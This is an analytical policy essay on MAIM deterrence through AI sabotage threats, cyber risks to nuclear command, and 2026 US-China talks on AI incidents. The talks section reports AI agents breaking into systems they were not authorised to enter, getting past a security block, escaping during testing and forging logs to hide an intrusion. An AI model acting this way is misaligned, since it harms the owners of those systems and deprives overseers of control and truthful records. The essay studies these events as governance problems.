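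## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that finds intruders in an AI laboratory has to worry about sabotage as well as theft. In March 2025 three Americans proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the great powers from racing for dominance. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return.

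Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say MAIM describes a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and they suggest ways to make that situation stable. The description could be wrong even if some of the advice is good.

### The premises and the ladder

The argument starts from the premise that a state that alone had superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja explain how a small lead might grow into such an advantage. Once AI models do the research on their successors without human help, which the two call an "intelligence recursion", progress could speed up so much that a rival a few months behind would never catch up.

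The next premise is that rivals would not accept this. Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and every government would also have to fear that the leading state might lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals could sabotage such a project, because frontier models need data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and only a few suppliers make the best chips. A state considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect others to wreck the project before it succeeds, and hold back.

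The threatened measures escalate in steps. A rival might begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those failed, it might bomb the data centre and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. The other side can back down at each step, and an attacker who is unsure what will work can try the milder measures first.

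*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and sabotage them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities, inspections to check what those centres are doing, and restraint in protecting AI projects against sabotage, because a heavily fortified project would look like a bid for dominance.

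Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They conclude that attribution matters less than critics suppose, since a developer has reason to fear losing its project no matter who sabotages it. That reasoning holds for the developer, but a government that blamed the wrong country for the damage could still start a war with it.

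### From a lead in AI to a disarming strike

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents with little effort. The possible means include drone swarms, missile defences and new weapons of mass destruction. Cyber attack might be quicker than any of these, because a state could use it without first building factories.

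To disarm a nuclear power this way, the leading state would have to find flaws in its rival's early-warning and command systems and get into them unnoticed. It would then have to disable them all at once, so that the rival's leaders couldn't see an attack coming or order retaliation. It would also have to destroy the rival's weapons or topple its government before engineers restored the systems.

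The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could make this reliable (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Nuclear powers already keep much of their command equipment off outside networks and could isolate it further. They could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes, which hackers cannot copy remotely. Submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft would each require a separate attack, and decoys would add more targets.

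Small chances of failure add up in such an attack. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of disabling each of ten missile submarines, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of disabling all ten, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against the real forces, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds.

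Fearon's argument relies on the defender having time to adapt. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, are less confident that the defender would have enough. They note that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due only in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI sped up weapons research enough, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could fix them. However, isolating a network takes far less time than building a submarine, and Generous and colleagues think the United States could probably keep some way to retaliate by preparing a wide variety of weapons. They admit that this could set off an arms race.

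A lead could also be too short to exploit. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and might keep up by stealing models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that six months could become an enormous gap once AI does its own research. Nobody can settle this from past progress, because no state has been through a period when AI did that.

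A complete and lasting advantage over a nuclear power therefore looks unlikely, but a temporary one in a regional war seems more plausible. Fearon accepts that a state able to clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications could gain a great deal in conventional fighting, at least for a while. Such an advantage might decide a battle over Taiwan without letting either side conquer the other.

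Leaders may act on their fears even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

### The war game on hacking nuclear command

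In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer of the Naval War College tested how people would behave if one side could disable the other's nuclear command system. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took it over. In the second it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

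The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon with "a high probability of success" that would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same weapon. Some teams were in both situations, and others were in neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
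|---|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the cyber weapon, also vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no cyber weapon | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

The teams that had a cyber weapon and were not vulnerable themselves were the most likely to use nuclear weapons. Vulnerable teams without a cyber weapon used none, and many of their players said that doubts about their own command system had made them more cautious. Many strategists had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, since a government that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them early.

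Players trusted the cyber weapon more than the briefing justified. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had not received the weapon still included an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command in their second plan. The weapon also encouraged other attacks. Of the 43 teams that planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack on its command system, and 19 of those combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces.

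Some teams responded to their vulnerability by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by making the launch automatic, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. A cyber attack on a state with such a policy could start a nuclear war, even if the attacker meant to prevent one.

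The game is limited as evidence. The players faced no live opponent, 71 per cent were American, and only 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts. Groups averaged about 29 teams, so 21 per cent is only about six teams. The cyber weapon in the scenario was also deliberately made stronger than those most states are likely to have. Still, a state with a much better hacking model than its rival would be in much the same position as the most aggressive teams, evenly matched with its rival in other respects but confident that it could disable the rival's deterrent. A government that wrongly believed it had a decisive advantage might be more dangerous than one that feared its rival had one.

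Schneider (2026) argues that command networks that depend on a few central hubs are efficient but tempt an enemy to attack deliberately, while complicated networks entangled with other systems make accidental escalation more likely. In the earlier study, she and her colleagues recommended relying less on central hubs and adding more connections between the points of control, so that attackers would be less confident of success.

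### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a large group of AI models doing fully autonomous AI research as a clear reason for sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears superintelligence would escape human control, objects that this red line comes too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that the final stage might move too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years.

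A developer could also approach the line in small steps. AI models might do half of a laboratory's research one year and nine-tenths the next, without any single change that seemed worth a war. A government cannot easily forbid dangerous research while allowing ordinary products, because a model that gets better at programming for customers usually gets better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. They point out that American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. The example is weak evidence, because a rival has little reason to black out the United States in peacetime. A state that believes superintelligence will decide its future has a much stronger reason to test a vague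 threat.

### Whether a rival could see the project and stop it

A rival can see a large data centre from space, but the building looks the same whether the AI running on its chips is answering customers' questions or designing the next model. Spies inside the company might know the difference, but they would still struggle to judge what a new model could do, since developers are often surprised by their own models and can improve them considerably after training.

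Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need a credible threat to get the inspections. The state could instead threaten something else, such as the rival's power grid, but that would look like blackmail and could start the conflict that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

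Stopping the project would be harder than finding it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something damages it. Malicious code might destroy chips, but a developer with several kinds of hardware at several sites could switch off the unaffected machines before the damage spread. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis describes exercises in which players representing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

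Attacks on the chip supply could cause a longer delay. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a powerful state could block that supply for months or years. But this would hurt companies worldwide, including many with no part in the project, and a rival could not do it discreetly. It also would not affect the chips already installed.

A state with the means to attack might still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of future American domination to a nuclear war now. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and recall that the United States risked nuclear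 war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### How likely sabotage would have to be

Suppose a state values a successful bid for superintelligence at 10, a sabotaged bid at −2, and holding back at 0. If *s* is the probability that sabotage succeeds, the bid has an expected value of 10(1 − *s*) − 2*s*, or 10 − 12*s*. This is negative only when *s* is greater than 10/12, so for MAIM to deter the state, its rivals must be more than 83 per cent likely to stop the project.

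More generally, if success is worth *V* and sabotage costs *C*, the required probability is *V*/(*V* + *C*).

| Value of success | Cost of being sabotaged | Sabotage must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 50 | 2 | 96% |
| 100 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

The first premise of MAIM therefore makes deterrence harder. If superintelligence really offers world domination, even a small chance of escaping sabotage may be enough to tempt a government. To succeed, a saboteur also has to notice the project in time, still have access to it, and do enough damage. If it has a 90 per cent chance of managing each step, its overall chance of success is only 73 per cent.

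Deterrence faces an even bigger problem if sabotage only delays a project. Suppose a sabotaged project still has a 30 per cent chance of winning later. Being sabotaged is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 2, or 1, which is better than holding back, so even certain sabotage would not deter this state.

RAND researchers also objected, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the example, holding back would then be worth −2 instead of 0. Even the worst outcome of a bid would be no worse than that, so the state would have nothing to lose by trying.

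Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined state, but argue that it would still help. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might choose safer kinds of research to avoid an attack. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its laboratories, rivals would at least know its intentions. Governments may also be more cautious than the calculation assumes, since few leaders want to risk a huge investment and a war for a small chance of success, although fear of what a rival might do could make them less cautious.

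Nuclear deterrence can work with much less certainty that an attempt will fail than deterring a bid for superintelligence requires, because a failed nuclear strike does far more damage to the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike that succeeds with probability *π*, costs *I* to carry out, and brings damage *D* if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if its prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is zero and the odds of success are even, the prize must exceed the damage from a nuclear war. A state whose bid for superintelligence fails could lose only a data centre, so at even odds it would be worth trying for a far smaller prize.

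The same model includes the danger that the leading state builds superintelligence but loses control of it. A state that had waited would then suffer as much as the one that raced, whereas a nuclear power that refrains from attacking can usually expect to survive.

States could make deterrence easier by threatening harsher penalties for a bid, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets. If a state stood to lose 10 instead of 2 from being sabotaged and punished, a 50 per cent chance of that would be enough to deter it from seeking a prize of 10. MIRI warns that such threats carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. States could also make restraint more attractive. A government loses far less by holding back if it can check that its rival is holding back too, so inspections could strengthen deterrence as much as better means of sabotage would.

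### Footholds in data centres

Hackers cannot count on breaking into a well-guarded data centre in the few weeks after their government decides to stop a project. A credible threat of cyber sabotage therefore requires access in peacetime, to the data centre or to the utilities that supply its power and cooling water. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states expand their arsenal of cyber attacks for this purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such preparation as normal and write that a cyber command "does not need much excuse" to develop attacks on AI data centres.

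A government that found intruders in an AI project's systems could not tell whether they meant to watch the project's progress, copy its weights, corrupt its training or shut it down. If the data centre also ran software for the armed forces, the intrusion could look like preparation for war. Hackers in the local power company would look much like Volt Typhoon. MAIM would thus give states a new reason to plant the hidden footholds that already contribute to the cybersecurity dilemma, in places where governments would especially fear them.

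The threat would also be hard to communicate. A state could hint at its access or cause a small malfunction as a warning, and Hendrycks and Khoja think such early attacks could show a rival it had crossed a line. But the state might lose one of its ways in with each warning, so it would have to be confident that it had others before it used the first.

Better defences could make deterrence less stable. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum generally favour deterrence because it would slow both sides, but they warn that AI projects might become highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. The leading state would probably reach this point first, since it could use its own models to find and repair flaws. This would weaken its rival's cyber threat at the stage when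 MAIM most depends on it.

MAIM also conflicts with efforts to prevent theft, because the same defences keep out both thieves and saboteurs. To keep MAIM stable, a government would have to leave its best projects open to a rival's saboteurs but not to the rival's spies, and criminals might use the same weaknesses. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would protect and hide its projects and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this policy risky too, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

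MAIM could restrain the race if both governments feared sabotage enough to accept inspections and avoid fully automated AI research. Without inspections, it would more probably intensify the race. Each side would want better hacking models to break into the other's data centres and find intruders in its own. Each would also have reason to hide its projects and finish them before a rival could act. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. They argue that these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, but a policy of preparing sabotage in peacetime would add to them.

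MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond, but the world would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war.

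*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would have less to gain by attacking it. The proposal draws on measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country that could survive both sabotage and a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike first, and it could do much of the preparation without entering anyone else's network. But if a rival feared that the United States was close to a decisive advantage, an American project that nobody could stop would alarm it, however defensive the project's protections were.

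## The US-China talks of 2026 on AI and cyber incidents

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI after a gap of more than two years. In September they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government offered to stop spying on the other or to give up hidden access to the other's infrastructure.

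### Earlier promises

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not cover military and political espionage. They also agreed to set up a hotline for cybercrime cases, a forerunner of the 2026 channel.

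The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer companies. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, when Xi was tightening control of the armed forces and the United States had just charged five PLA officers with commercial hacking. The agreement probably reinforced the decline, which did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Compliance was hard to judge because it depended on the purpose of the theft, and a stolen engine design can help both an aircraft maker and an air force.

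Also in 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, drew up a voluntary United Nations norm. Under the norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. This wording arguably leaves out both hidden access and damage that no government intended.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that each side wanted to keep people in control whatever the other did, so neither needed to inspect the other. A promise to give up something useful would be much harder to obtain without inspections.

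### The May summit and the summer's break-ins

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. The ministry gave no agenda, and the White House at first issued no matching announcement. Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that Trump told reporters he had also raised cybersecurity, and that Xi had responded by talking about American attacks in China.

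Over the summer, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was breached in July. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* says that nearly 700 agents, all built on OpenAI models, were involved and that they forged logs to hide the intrusion. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) instead describes a single OpenAI agent that escaped during testing, and says an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Both accounts treat the break-in as a failure of control.

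Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. As the company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

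CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, reports that an OpenAI agent also breached a government health institute in June. The agent was collecting Australian medical data when it ran into a security block. It found a way into the institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised on 28 September.

These incidents gave the two governments something to discuss in their planned dialogue. The Next Web reported that by early September, AI-directed cyber attacks were at the top of Washington's list for Xi's visit. American officials wanted laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and to share information that could stop an attack from spreading. They also feared a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, while Beijing was privately anxious about Mythos itself. American delegates warned Chinese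 officials not to rely on their national firewall, which blocks websites and would do little against a swarm of AI agents.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the Trump-Xi summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit began in Washington on 24 September. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) noted that the announcement did not define an incident. In its statement, China also promised a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November. The two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed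 forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House did not want to go further. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

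It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it was already running. But in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

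Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's published account is more general. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. The specific promise is therefore known only from Bessent, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work.

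Even a written promise would be difficult to check, because the same weapon could wait for an officer's approval or act without it, depending on a software setting that satellites cannot detect and its owner could change in minutes. Human involvement is also a weak safeguard if the person trusts the machine. CCTV News retells a CNN report from September that an American analyst passed on a chatbot's misidentification of a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found the error.

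It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November took place. Wallstreetcn reported that China's foreign ministry declined in October to give a date. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But in a Caixin article on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next session as scheduled for that month.

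### How an accident could look like an attack

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that gets loose and enters the network of a Chinese port. The agent copies passwords and tries to reach the crane controls, because its task is to get into as many systems as it can. Chinese investigators see traffic from an American data centre, an American model and an attempt to reach the crane controls, which is also what they would expect to see if US Cyber Command were preparing to shut down the port. If the agent has forged logs, as the agents at Hugging Face reportedly did, the investigators may not trust their own records.

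Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, warns that governments that distrust each other may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. During a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might cut off the port, search for more intruders and retaliate before anyone in Washington knew an agent was missing.

The Americans could use the channel to send the time the test began, the addresses of the servers, the accounts the agent had used and a list of the systems it had touched. If these details matched what the Chinese found, they would show that the sender had the agent's records. If the Americans promised to shut the agent down at a certain minute and the traffic stopped then, that would show they controlled it.

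None of this would prove that the break-in was an accident, since a military unit that had ordered it would have the same records and off switch. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is better evidence, because a deliberate attacker would give up its access by sending one. Even then, a government might sacrifice one foothold to make the victim stop looking for others.

The value of a message also depends on how likely an attacker would be to send a false one. The table assumes that Washington would report 90 per cent of real accidents, and uses invented figures to show how far a message should change Beijing's mind.

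| Belief that the intrusion was deliberate, before the message | Chance that an attacker would send a false explanation | Belief after the message |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 80% | 57% |

The message nearly removes Beijing's suspicion in calm times but barely reduces it in a crisis, when Beijing is already suspicious and the Americans would have more reason to lie.

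The channel could also lead Beijing to treat silence as a sign of guilt. With the figures in the first row, if no message came, Beijing should raise its estimate of the probability that the intrusion was deliberate from 20 to 64 per cent. That would be too high if Washington often did not know about accidents. If Washington reported only half of them, the estimate should rise to 26 per cent. The lower reporting rate may be more realistic, because another group of agents ran a German wiki for two months in 2026 before two outside researchers noticed, according to The Next Web.

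A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But in February 2023, just after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and China refused the call.

### Reporting incidents

Notification is the easiest thing to agree on because neither side has to give up a weapon. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what Beijing wanted to settle. The two sides would first have to define what counts as a serious risk. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that failed to report. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant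 agencies.

A government could check compliance only after the fact, by comparing the reports it received with the intrusions it found. Companies' own disclosures and their reports to other regulators would help. OpenAI, for example, filed an incident report with the European Commission. These checks would probably miss an accident that never left a laboratory.

Neither side is likely to report its spy agencies' own operations, since disclosure would end them. The hardest case would be an AI agent that escaped from a secret military test, because an honest explanation would reveal the programme. Defining a serious incident could also be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that the American benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities is classified, because publishing it could reveal something about American operations.

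### Keeping hacking tools from criminals and terrorists

Both governments would gain if criminals and terrorists could not get the strongest hacking models. The governments could ask companies to test models before release, verify customers and watch for misuse. Abiri argues that these safeguards should come next, because notification helps only after an incident has happened.

Each side could check part of this by testing the other's public models for dangerous skills and weak safeguards, as American testers already do with Chinese models. Neither could test models the other kept private, and test results for open-weight models would come too late for copies people had already downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless advise against using the talks to make China restrict open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University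 in Shanghai rejects risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US" and warns against treating open-source models in general as a security threat.

Neither country has an agency that can both test the most advanced models and enforce a deal. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has the best testers in the American government, but it cannot stop a release and relies on companies to cooperate. China has no evaluator with clear authority. An agreement that required either government to certify its companies' models would therefore need institutions that do not yet exist.

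An agreement on "non-state" groups would not cover intelligence agencies. But China's Ministry of State Security hires private contractors, and the Trump administration wants American companies to disrupt foreign networks. Each government could therefore call the other's contractors criminals while exempting its own from the agreement.

### Limits on entering infrastructure

The most useful agreement for preventing a war would keep both sides out of each other's power grids and water systems. In *Cyber Redlines and China* (2026), Elizabeth Vish of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a red line around civilian systems that have no espionage value. She writes, "Regardless of intent, mere presence is enough." This would cover footholds like Volt Typhoon's, which the UN norm arguably does not. The rule would also avoid the main weakness of the 2015 agreement,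 because a victim would not have to prove why the intruder was there.

The victim would still have to find the intrusion and prove who was behind it. Inspectors could not search every foreign hacking unit for stolen passwords, so each country would have to search its own networks. To convince the other side, it might have to reveal how it had detected the intrusion. Volt Typhoon showed that intrusions can go unnoticed for years, so a government could break the promise for that long before anyone found out.

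A rule based on presence would also make every stray agent a violation. The two governments could exempt intrusions that the responsible side reported promptly and helped to remove, but a state that was caught might then claim that agents it had sent for sabotage had escaped from a test. The exemption would have to be narrow, perhaps covering only intrusions reported before the victim complained.

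Xiao suggests a milder approach, in which the two countries identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The analyst Paul Triolo also thinks the talks could define red lines, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious until the two sides have built some trust through technical exchanges. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants agreed red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, where he thinks a total ban is unrealistic.

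Vish would enforce her red line with penalties such as tighter import controls, applied whatever else was happening between the two countries. She says little about what the United States would give up. American planners prepared to disable Iran's power grid and reportedly placed code in Russia's, and they would presumably want similar options in a war with China. Beijing would have little reason to remove its footholds while Washington kept its own, and neither could verify that the other had left. Both governments also find espionage too useful to trade away. Leaving out footholds and espionage made it easier to agree on a channel, but it left in place the intrusions that could make a message sent through it hard to believe.

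Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the AI race. When he announced the understanding on military AI in an interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.
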